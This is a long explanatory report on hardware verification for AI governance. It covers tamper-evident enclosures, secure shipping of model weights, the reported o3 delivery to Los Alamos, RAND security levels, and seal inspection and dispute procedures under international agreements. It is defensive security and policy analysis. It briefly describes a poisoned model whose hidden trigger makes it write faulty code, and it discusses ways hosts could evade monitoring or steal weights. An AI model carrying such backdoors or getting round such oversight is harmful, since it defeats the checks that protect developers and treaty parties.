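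In the version that Petrie and Aarne find most promising, all data to and from the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor, so the processor doesn't need to rely on what the accelerator reports about its own activity. They suggest building the processor into the network card, because cloud companies already fit their own network cards and every large training run has to send data between servers.

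Both sides also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne would publish its design so that each side could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. Alternatively, the machine could use three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result when they disagree. Secretly changing one processor would then not be enough to produce a false statement, though it might disrupt the machine.

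The enclosure needs different capabilities for different purposes:

| Purpose | What the enclosure has to do | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how the owner has used an accelerator | Leave a trace that an inspector can find | A visit |
| Keeping model weights secret | Erase keys and data before an intruder can read them | A visit, a new key and a fresh copy of the weights |
| Enforcing limits on future use | Disable the accelerator before the owner can remove the limits | The accelerator |

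Tamper evidence may be enough for verification if the host cares about getting caught, because hiding a large training run would require opening many enclosures. Suppose the host has opened a tenth of them and an inspector notices the tampering in only half of the opened ones she examines. If she examines 60 enclosures at random, she has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one that was opened.

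Evidence of tampering doesn't stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught. A state that decides to leave an agreement could open all its enclosures in public, remove the guarantee processors and start training. To prevent this, the enclosure has to make the accelerator unusable before the owner can reach it. Petrie and Aarne discuss overloading the chip with a stored electrical charge, setting tiny one-time switches throughout it, or burning it with a heat-producing material. Only the first is easy to add to existing accelerators.

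Model weights fall between these cases. They have to be unencrypted while the accelerator computes with them, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for tamper protection around the computing chips as well as the chip that stores the keys. It leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment and mentions erasure as one option.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests another way to enforce limits. Each accelerator would contain thousands of separate security blocks, each checking for a valid licence before letting the chip work. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. This would avoid much of the difficulty of building an enclosure, but only chip designers could add the blocks, and accelerators already in data centres would not benefit.

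The flexHEG plan has a similar timing problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that new accelerators with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. They therefore looked for parts that could be added to existing machines. They also concluded that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but could not estimate how much effort this would take per device. The effort matters because a method that takes a national laboratory three months per server is a serious threat to one set of model weights, but of little use for secretly freeing 10,000 accelerators.

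Jonathan Happel's company TamperSec is developing an enclosure specifically for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, the company claimed that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. It was hiring engineers to design sensor layers and meshes and test them under heat and electrical interference. No test results for the enclosure seem to be public, so there is no good way to judge the claim.

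Happel's work on GPU fingerprints is better documented. Tee and Happel matched a single new measurement to the correct GPU among 24 H200s 98.8 per cent of the time, but they had not yet established whether the fingerprint survives transport or large temperature changes.

### Heat, cables and repairs

A security module can sit in sealed resin because it uses little power. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them can produce up to 9.6 kilowatts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an enclosure has to let this heat out without weakening the security boundary, and that adapting existing designs may take substantial work.

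Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to cool hardware inside a tamper-detecting enclosure. A very thin protective layer could fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well. In an air-cooled server, air could pass through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe would have to cross the boundary. These designs are sketches, and each would need testing with the sensors running. Radio monitoring would be particularly hard to calibrate if moving coolant or stronger fans constantly changed the radio pattern.

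*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that cables are also a problem, because fast connections between chips have to cross the enclosure's boundary. Somebody could tap a cable outside the enclosure without triggering any sensor, so the data has to be encrypted before it leaves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power, though dedicated circuits could reduce that.

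A bigger enclosure would keep more of the cables inside, and would be easier to design because it wouldn't have to fit tightly around each chip. But it would have to be opened more often for repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 1 per cent chance of needing a repair in a given year. The chance that at least one accelerator in the enclosure needs a repair that year is then about 8 per cent for a server with eight accelerators and about 52 per cent for a rack of 72.

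The operator could install spare accelerators from the start and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between others. Otherwise, somebody has to open the enclosure, replace the part and switch the sensors back on, preferably with an inspector present. Radio monitoring can resume after the repair once the system takes a new reference measurement, but a broken mesh has to be replaced.

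An operator could even treat the whole building as the enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a digital fingerprint of everything a data centre sends out, so that an outside party can later check whether the declared work accounts for the traffic. Optical splitters would let both sides watch the gateway without interfering with each other. Technicians could then repair servers freely. But the plan relies on no other connection leaving the building, so somebody would have to inspect the walls, ducts and roof.

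Radio monitoring needs continuous power, even while the server is being shipped. The researchers advise treating any loss of power as a loss of integrity, because somebody could have altered the monitor while it was off. They had not tested the system under the cold, humidity and shocks of transport. A server travelling from Hungary to Türkiye would therefore need a battery that lasts the whole trip and sensors that tolerate bumps in the road.

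It may be better to ship the server with its sensors off, under ordinary seals and escort, and switch the sensors on after an inspection in Türkiye. The module would generate its keys only then, so nobody could have copied them in the warehouse near Sofia. But someone could still add an implant during the journey, and the enclosure would then protect the implant too. A cover that supplies its own key needs no power during shipping, so it would be a better solution if somebody could make one large enough for a server.

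### Ten false alarms a month

Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month. The operator would still get about 10 false alarms a month, or 120 a year, and each would require a visit or a replacement.

An operator can tolerate alarms that erase only the keys. In a fleet of 10,000 servers, a two-week wait for inspectors leaves about five out of use at any time, which hardly matters. If visas and access negotiations stretch the wait to three months, about 30 are out of use. The main expense is labor, because a qualified person has to examine each affected server, decide whether to trust it again and register a new key.

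False alarms cost much more if they destroy the accelerators. At about $400,000 a server, the price implied by the Malaysian customs seizure, 120 false alarms a year would cost $48 million, or 1.2 per cent of the whole fleet's cost. After about four years, the losses would reach nearly 5 per cent. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a total cost increase of roughly that much if regulations required the system, so nothing would be left to pay for the enclosures. Permanent disablement therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than key erasure.

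False alarms also help a dishonest host hide tampering. If it opens one enclosure a year, it can blame a faulty sensor, because that alarm will be among some 120 false ones. The inspecting party would have to re-inspect every server that raised an alarm. Counting alarms would catch only cruder cheating, such as opening many enclosures in a month. If false alarms occur independently, 20 or more should occur in only about one month in 300. But they may not be independent, since one failed cooling pump could set off alarms in a whole row of servers in an afternoon, so the inspecting party would also need temperature and power records that the host can't edit.

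## Shipping model weights and the delivery to Los Alamos

An enclosure can protect model weights inside a server, but the weights must first be delivered there. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with armed security and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, to be installed on the Venado supercomputer. Almost nothing else about the custody of those weights is public.

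### What is public about the delivery

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model in the same series on Venado. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on safety. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the same plan that day. The announcement did not explain how the weights would travel.

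The detail about the briefcases comes from Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article. Keating visited Los Alamos in January, eight months after the delivery, and does not attribute the detail to anyone. The article discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3. NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, published nearly the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of naming the model. The table compares the public information with what a custody record should contain.

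| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What was in the cases? | The weights of o3, according to Vox |
| Who carried them? | An OpenAI representative with armed security; no names, and no employer for the guards |
| When did they travel, and from where? | They arrived in May 2025; no exact date or starting point |
| Did the drives have seals or encryption? | Not public |
| Who received them, and who held any key? | Not public |
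| Did anyone check that the files had arrived unchanged? | Not public |
| Where did the drives go afterwards? | Not public |
| Who controls the copy on Venado now? | Not public |

A nuclear weapons laboratory has good reasons not to publish its security procedures, so this silence is not evidence of weak controls. But it means outsiders can't cite the delivery as proof that a particular method works. Locked cases and armed guards would not show whether somebody had copied the drives before the trip.

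It is also unclear when Venado moved to a secure network. Vox reports that it moved in August so that scientists could use it for weapons research. The laboratory's statement of 28 August dates the move to "earlier this year", which could mean that month or several months before. If Vox is right, the weights arrived about three months before the move. A custody record would have to include the date, because a change of network can change who can reach the machine.

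OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) mentions the deployment again and refers to "models" in the plural. It is not public whether the weights of newer models have been delivered since o3's and, if so, how they were transported.

### Keeping a file unchanged and keeping it secret

Unlike the owner of a stolen crate of accelerators, the owner of copied model weights still has the original and may never learn of the theft, as SecurityWeek noted in 2024. The copy is valuable because a model is expensive to train but cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent to produce roughly 750 words with a trained model. A thief also avoids any monitoring and restrictions the owner had put on the model.

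A seal may reveal that somebody opened the case, but it can't delete a copy the thief has already made. The sender therefore needs encryption to keep the weights secret. Checking their integrity, meaning that the file wasn't changed on the way, requires a different tool.

The usual integrity check is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long whether the file is an email or two terabytes of weights. Changing a single weight changes about half the bits in the code, and no practical way to make a different file with the same code is publicly known. The sender hashes the file before it leaves, and the recipient hashes what arrives. If the codes match, the file is unchanged, even if the box was left open overnight in a warehouse.

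The code doesn't have to be secret, but the recipient must be sure it is the sender's. The recipient must therefore get it by another route, such as a signed message or a phone call between people who know each other. If the code travels in the briefcase with the file, someone who replaces the file can replace the code too.

Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can read it. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so a thief with an encrypted drive can't find the right one by trying them all. But the thief can keep the drive and wait for the key to leak. The sender should therefore send the key separately and release it as late as possible.

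*SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires encrypted physical media for large transfers of weights between protected sites. It also calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights or their keys. One way to enforce this is to split the key, K. One person holds a random number R of the same length, and the other holds K ⊕ R, which is K with its bits flipped wherever R has a 1. Neither number alone reveals anything about K, but combining them gives (K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K.

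### A shipment to Türkiye, step by step

Suppose an American developer licenses a model to the company in Türkiye that hosts the server from Hungary. It sends two terabytes of weights on a drive, and the shipment goes like this:

1. The developer hashes the weights and sends the code to Türkiye by a separate route. The code will still be valid if somebody later breaks the seal.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a new key made for this shipment alone. After this, someone who breaks the seal and copies the drive gets only scrambled data.
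3. A member of staff seals the drive in a case and sends the seal's number and photographs separately. If the seal breaks at this stage, the developer can fit another and correct the record.
4. Each person who takes over the case checks the seal and signs the custody record. If the seal was intact in Budapest and broken in Sofia, investigators know which part of the trip to examine.
5. In Türkiye, an inspector whom the developer trusts checks the seal before anyone connects the drive. If it is broken, the developer destroys the key and sends a new drive with a new key.
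6. The receiving server proves its identity and software by attestation. A broken seal on the drive has no bearing on this, but a broken seal on the server does, because an intruder may have copied its signing key.
7. The two key holders release the key to that server alone. This is the last point at which finding a broken seal can prevent a loss.
8. The server decrypts the weights and hashes them, and the inspector compares the result with the developer's code. If the codes match, the weights are unchanged even if the seal was broken. If they differ, she rejects the file even if the seal is perfect.

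The seal check is useful in step 5 because the developer can still withhold the key. If the case has been opened, the developer loses a drive and a few days. If somebody notices the damage a week after the key's release, a thief may already have the encrypted file and need only the key, which is by then in use in Türkiye.

If the case has been opened, somebody may also have altered the drive's electronics to attack the machine that reads it, and checking the file's hash won't detect that. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device. The inspector should therefore refuse to connect the drive, or at most read it on an isolated computer that she can throw away afterward.

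An intact seal does not prove that nobody opened the case, so the developer would do better to assume that somebody copies the encrypted file on every trip, and to make those copies useless. Once the server has the weights, it can store them under a new key that never leaves it, and both sides can destroy the shipping key. If no copy of the shipping key survives, a thief who copied the drive cannot obtain the key later and decrypt the weights.

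### Exposure after decryption

Until step 7, a thief targeting the shipment needs both the drive and the key. After that, the weights are in readable form on a working machine, and a thief who can get into that machine doesn't need the drive or the key. An administrator could copy the weights from the server while the drive spends three years in a safe with its seal intact and its custody record complete. The weights are also exposed for much longer, because the trip takes days and the model may run for years.

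The number of copies also grows. If one copy of the model needs eight GPUs and the data centre uses 160 to serve customers, there are 20 decrypted copies, plus any copies on disks and in backups. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers get around an organisation's main defences.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to protect the weights at this stage through the design of the machines. The weights would be decrypted only inside the accelerator, which would encrypt its data again before the rest of the server could read it. Machines with direct access to the weights would run only tested and signed software, and staff could not write and run code on them interactively.

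The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that wrote the standard, acknowledges that current accelerators don't meet it, partly because Nvidia's GPUs still depend on the server's main processor. Current products also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract the weights.

The standard also includes a cruder safeguard, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected area. A connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second can still carry a great deal of text, but copying a two-terabyte file through it would take about 231 days. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy the same file in a little over half an hour. The limit therefore helps only if guards also control drives, and every authorised shipment is an exception that needs its own protection.

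None of this stops a customer from recording the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. RAND calls this distillation and lists it separately because the attacker doesn't need access to the weights.

### An unchanged model can still be unsafe

A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer hashed, but it does not show how the model behaves. If somebody had poisoned the training data so that the model writes faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears, the hash would still match in Türkiye. The developer has to test the model for such behaviour, and tests may miss a well-hidden trigger.

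The hash also identifies a file on a disk, which may not be the model that answers users. The host could store the correct file and run another, or add software that changes the answers. Hosts may also alter the weights for good reasons. They might train the model further on their own data, or round the weights so that it runs faster, and either change produces a completely different hash. Somebody then has to hash the new version and record who made it and which version they started from, or the next inspector will have no hash to compare it with.

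### Which attackers these measures could stop

For a 2024 report, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. The report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic criminals, and level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* compares an attacker at the top level to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

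Encryption, a sealed case and a careful handover record would probably stop a luggage thief, and most crime syndicates if the key stays safe. An insider who holds the whole key could defeat all three protections, which is why the key is split between two people. A state could recruit both people, alter the receiving machine or wait to steal the weights until they are running. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover.

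An attacker may also ignore the shipment and target the developer. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, protecting a drive to level 5 does little against a state that can take the same weights from the developer's computers. Too little is public about the Los Alamos delivery to assign it a level.

RAND's 2024 levels address theft, copying and imitation, but not alteration of the weights. Later work is broader. The SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also treats malicious modification and sabotage as separate threats. Level 5 is still a goal, which the Task Force wants companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029.

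In July 2026 RAND added a parallel set of five levels for research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how, some as simple as a brief conversation or a look at a screen. Weights are easier to protect in this respect because they are a single digital object that someone can hash, encrypt and lock in a case.

### Customs and compelled access

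Customs officers might open the case on its way to Türkiye, just as the TIR rules let them open sealed trucks when they suspect fraud. They would find only an encrypted file, but the seal would be broken. Sending a replacement might not help, because officers could open that one too. The developer and the host should agree beforehand on what to do if this happens. For example, the courier could watch the examination, fit a new numbered seal and record the old and new numbers. The inspector would still have to decide whether she trusts the drive enough to connect it.

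Encryption in transit does not protect the weights if the host country's government orders the data centre to hand them over after step 7. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. That warning is about companies based in such countries, but a developer using a foreign host is in at least as weak a position, because it controls neither the building nor the staff. Before releasing the key, the developer has to decide whether it could accept that government having the weights. If not, it can keep them in its own country and let customers in Türkiye use the model over a network.

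## Sealed AI hardware under an agreement among several countries

A developer that distrusts a foreign host can keep its weights at home, but governments that agree to limit AI development would each have to rely on evidence from buildings that a rival controls, because the servers that worry them are already in one another's territory. If several countries took part, each government would probably also have to rely on inspections that its own staff did not carry out.

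Researchers who have published detailed designs for such an agreement disagree about how much a seal can do. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, CSET, 2021) combines an initial inspection with tools meant to preserve its result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that both sides verify the hardware and then monitor it in enclosures of various sizes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026 working draft) uses guarded buildings and records of network traffic rather than relying on seals or signing keys alone.

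| Design | What inspectors examine at the start | What somebody watches afterwards | Who has to trust what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelsteadt | The parts of a machine that AI must not control, and their code | Hashes of the code, and the machine's electromagnetic emissions | The inspecting party trusts that the hash comes from the code in use; the host trusts that the sensor gives away no secrets |
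| Harack and colleagues | The building, all the hardware in it and its connections | Cameras, other sensors and signed replies from the hardware | Both sides trust hardware they have checked together, and a data centre in a neutral country |
| Cankaya | The wiring and the monitoring devices | People, doors, radio and sound emissions, and network traffic | Each side trusts its own computers, plus simple optical parts that both can examine |

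### Keeping one inspection valid

Mittelsteadt wrote about military machines such as drones, so the design needs some adapting for servers. Suppose states agree that only a human may order a drone to fire. The drone's owner will not show all of its software to foreigners, so Mittelsteadt divides the drone into parts. Inspectors may examine the "verification zones", such as the system that releases weapons. They never see the "quarantine zones", which they assume contain AI. Inspectors trace the instructions that reach the weapons, and the drone fails the inspection if any could come from a quarantine zone.

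An inspection result could become worthless the same day, because the owner can change the software once the inspector has left. Mittelsteadt offers several remedies. The inspector can hash the code and compare the result on her next visit, or a device inside the drone could hash the code regularly and broadcast the result. The owner could also scramble the code so that the inspector can keep a copy without understanding it, though in 2021 even the best scrambling took only about a day to undo. A sensor could also learn the drone's electromagnetic emissions while it runs approved code, and raise an alarm if they change. In research that Mittelsteadt cites, a similar sensor detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time.

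Hashing would suit a server's firmware, but an altered server could still supply a clean copy to be checked, and the lid would still need a seal. The emissions sensor is less promising because there may be no stable pattern for it to learn. A drone repeats a limited set of tasks, but a server in a data centre may run a different customer's job every hour.

Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from the former American official Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, the frequency of checks matters as much as their quality. If inspectors check the seals once a year, a host that opens a server the day after a visit has almost a year before anyone is likely to notice.

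### Enclosures from a rack to a whole building

In the Oxford design, inspectors do most of their work at the beginning. They confirm that the building matches its plans and contains only the declared hardware, with only the declared connections. After they leave, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors watch for tampering. The hardware also signs and returns messages every few seconds, so a host that took a machine apart would interrupt the replies. Inspectors come back when the host needs to repair or replace something, when the inspecting party challenges the host, and at random times.

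Harack and colleagues consider enclosures of several sizes, the largest being a whole data centre. A smaller one is a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together, such as one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Inspectors could examine a pod's contents and then monitor the gateway through which data enters and leaves.

Armed forces might prefer a data centre in a shipping container because they don't want a rival to know where their computers are. Both sides would inspect the container in a shared facility, and the host could then take it anywhere. The inspecting party would keep receiving signed replies from it through the host's network, without learning its location. If the replies stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back for re-inspection.

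Of these arrangements, the container comes closest to relying on one inspection and a seal, and the paper proposing it calls it highly speculative. A rival might locate the container by setting off a small tremor and timing how long the container's sensors took to detect it. Repairs are also a problem, because the host would have to leave a failed accelerator in place or haul the whole container back to the shared facility.

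Like a joint examination of the server in Hungary, the shared facility keeps either side from altering the hardware after the other has tested it.

The signed replies are the weak point, because they prove little if the host has copied the keys, as researchers did with server processors in 2025. Harack and colleagues would therefore give chips, network switches and sensors separate keys, so that a cheating host would have to defeat several devices at once. Separate keys help only if the devices have different designs.

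### Guards, cables and three sets of computers

Cankaya assumes that the host and the inspecting party are rival states with the best hackers in the world. Cankaya thinks anti-tamper devices help, but that nobody is likely to be able to guarantee soon that they will stop such a host. So cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the building constantly and record who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors check any seals only occasionally.

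The evidence about how the host uses its servers comes from network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. It works like this:

1. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. The host keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
2. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random and demands the matching data. If the host can't produce it, the host has failed the check.
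3. The data goes into an isolated room in the host's own building. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party.
4. All three repeat the computation and check it against the agreement's rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

Both sides have to trust a few simple parts, such as a splitter that duplicates a light signal, but neither has to trust a chip that the other made. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

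This makes an implant in a server less useful to the host, because the results of forbidden work usually have to be sent somewhere, and the taps record the traffic. The host might try to get data out by radio or through the power lines instead. Cankaya aims to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, since stopping them completely is much harder. The monitoring is meant to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are goals for a system that nobody has built. The draft doesn't explain how to install the equipment securely. This is a large omission, because a tap on the wrong cable would produce valid hashes of the wrong traffic.

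Other proposals also keep inspectors involved after the first visit. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the example of American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a federal inspector is present. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, including interviews and whistleblowers, and lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems engineers still have to solve. Some researchers worked on several of these proposals, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than the count suggests.

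### Whose seal counts

Suppose five countries sign an agreement, and a Hungarian inspector examines and seals a server bound for Türkiye. If the other members insist on examining it too, they have to open it as many as four more times, breaking the latest seal each time. If they accept her seal instead, they rely on her skill and her government's honesty.

Harack and colleagues describe ways to divide the work of inspection. An international body could inspect every site directly. It could instead check that each member has put the common rules into its own law and leave inspections to national regulators, as international bodies largely do in civil aviation and shipping. Members could also send teams of experts to inspect one another. Inspecting parties tend to prefer direct inspection because it gives them better information, while hosts tend to prefer their own regulators, who can keep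 secrets from foreigners.

Under Article 22 of the TIR Convention, customs officers along a route generally accept an intact seal from another member country, though they may add their own. A foreign seal they accept has the same legal protection as a national one. An agreement on AI hardware could copy both rules. If one member distrusted another's seal, adding its own would take less work than a second inspection, but five seals on every lid would probably be neglected, as the seals on New Jersey's voting machines were.

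Customs authorities also recognise one another's vetting of companies. Since 2012, the United States and the European Union have treated companies in each other's trusted-trader programmes as lower risk. Officers examine those companies' shipments less often but can still open any of them. This would be a sensible model for AI hardware, because a member that accepted a partner's work would still carry out its own inspections, but fewer of them.

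The precedent has limits, however. Customs authorities usually all want to catch smugglers, whereas a government that hosts forbidden AI work would be complicit in the violation. Trusted-trader status also reflects how a company protects its shipments in general, not the condition of a particular server. Even a thorough customs examination compares a load with its paperwork and does not look for implants.

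### Customs openings, handovers and repairs

Customs officers who open a truck in transit under the TIR system must record the new seals and the checks they made in the carnet, the customs document that travels with the truck. If an accident breaks a seal, the authorities on the spot write a certified report. Both procedures restore the paper record, but that isn't enough for a server, because the record doesn't show what else happened while the lid was open. The agreement could limit customs officers to the outer crate and require any server they do open to be re-inspected on arrival.

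Most gaps in a custody record will probably have duller causes, such as a driver who leaves before anyone signs. Suppose the server changes hands five times: from the inspector to a truck, to the warehouse near Sofia, to another truck, to Turkish customs and to the data centre. If each handover has a 2 per cent chance of leaving an unrecorded gap, and the gaps are independent, the chance of an unbroken record is:

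0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

These invented numbers show how small lapses add up. If 10,000 servers travel in 100 truckloads, about ten truckloads would have an unrecorded gap in custody, and the inspecting party wouldn't know which ten. Cutting out the Sofia warehouse would remove two handovers and raise the chance that a truckload arrives without a gap to 94 per cent. Halving the error rate at all five handovers would raise it to 95 per cent.

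Avellar warns that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings. A treaty could at least make those records easier to obtain. They can still be false, so inspectors should compare a carrier's tracking data with the warehouse's own receipts.

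Repairs continue for as long as the server runs. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each would need about 360 replacements a year, or roughly one a day. The estimate is rough because it is based on about five replacements a year, and it leaves out fans, power supplies and network cards. An inspector who lives nearby could handle one repair a day, but one who needs a visa and a flight for each visit could not.

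### How many servers to check

Now suppose that the 10,000 sealed servers are in place and that the host has secretly opened 100 of them. Inspectors choose servers at random and examine the seals. The chance that they catch at least one opened server is approximately:

1 − (1 − share opened × chance that a check finds tampering)<sup>number of checks</sup>

If the host has opened 1 per cent of the servers, and a check on an opened server finds the tampering 80 per cent of the time, each random check has a 0.8 per cent chance of catching the host. The inspectors then need about 373 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The table gives other cases, all with invented numbers.

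| Chance that a check finds tampering | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one opened server |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

If inspectors never check the seals, they have no chance of catching a host that opens servers, however good the seals are. A larger fleet doesn't require many more checks, though. If the host had opened 1,000 servers out of 100,000, about 373 checks would still be enough.

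As with altered chips in a batch, sampling is much less effective when the host opens only one server out of 10,000. Checking 373 servers then gives about a 3 per cent chance of finding that server. Harack and colleagues warn that one altered device may be enough for some attacks, such as when it sits in a pod and can read all its neighbours' data. Inspectors would have to check every server in such a pod.

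The inspectors may not need a 95 per cent chance of catching cheating to deter it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on finding nuclear weapons in orbit, judges inspections partly by the risk of discovery that a violator faces. Cankaya says that deterrence requires the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, to exceed the expected gain. If the penalty were ten times the gain, any chance above 10 per cent would deter the host, and 14 checks would provide it. But a government may believe that a lead in AI is worth almost any penalty.

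Members are more likely to catch the host if they share the results of their seal checks. If each of five members examines 75 seals and relies only on its own results, each has about a 45 per cent chance of catching the host. If they pool their results, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. If one member is the host's ally and reports every seal as intact, the other four still have about a 91 per cent chance together. The ally would do more harm if it had carried out the first inspection of every server, because later seal checks would not reveal anything that inspection had missed or concealed.

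These figures assume that the seal works as its designers expect. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the host can defeat that type of seal completely. If it can, every check will miss the tampering. The overall chance of catching the host with 373 checks falls from 95 to 76 per cent, and checking all 10,000 servers raises it only to 80 per cent. A second, different kind of seal on each lid would help, as it does on nuclear containers.

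### A broken seal in Türkiye

If an inspector in Türkiye finds a torn seal, the data centre's manager may say that a trolley hit the rack. The inspector then has to judge whether the tear was an accident or a sign of cheating, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If a host can blame every anomaly on an accident, the risk of getting caught no longer deters it, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting party treats every anomaly as cheating.

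Honest hosts would also face false accusations. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1 per cent of intact seals, then in 373 checks they would flag about four untouched servers along with about three opened ones. The paper on the Outer Space Treaty deals with false alarms through a second, different inspection, and an agreement on servers would need one too.

Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that ends by attributing each anomaly to a fault or to malice. That may be too much to hope for with a torn piece of tape. It would be safer to decide what happens when nobody can tell. One possible procedure is:

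1. The host reports the broken seal within a day and stops using the server.
2. Inspectors from two members, one of them acceptable to the host, compare the seal with the photographs from its installation and review the camera footage and repair log.
3. They open and re-inspect the server, even if the explanation is convincing. If it passes, they fit a new seal.
4. If they can't agree, the host may replace the server but may not return it to service. Nobody has to declare the host guilty.
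5. If unexplained breaks exceed an agreed number in a year, inspectors re-inspect a larger random sample.

The main advantage is that the immediate penalty falls on a server rather than a government. Few governments would leave a treaty over the loss of a $400,000 server. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could, by contrast, define a host's refusal to allow access as a procedural violation, which would be much easier to prove than secret tampering.

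The procedure also has to protect the host, because an inspecting party could damage a seal as a pretext for looking around the building. Harack and colleagues raise a similar concern about challenge inspections, which a state might request for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The right of access should therefore cover the server, its surroundings and the relevant records, but not the rest of the site. Each side should also keep its own copy of the original seal photographs, with another copy in a third country, so that nobody can win a dispute by replacing the photographs.

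### Accepting seals or returning to open the servers

Checking a seal is quick and takes far less labour than opening a server. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect the world's millions of AI chips fully and frequently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes on-site inspection as ready to use now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. A government might also allow foreign inspectors to photograph seals for a week each year but refuse any agreement that let them open its machines.

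Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors who only look and listen in an AI data centre would learn little beyond the layout, the equipment and how it is connected, which is what they came to see. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at much more sensitive sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Secrecy is a stronger objection when inspectors need to connect their own equipment, or when the servers are on a military base. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres separate from military bases.

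Avellar describes cheaper kinds of access. Inspectors could pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy. This saves the inspectors a trip, but removing a chip from a sealed server breaks the seal. The owner should therefore send the whole server or have an inspector present. Video tours cost even less, though AI can now generate a convincing false feed. Inspectors can make a feed harder to fake by asking staff to do something unexpected on camera.

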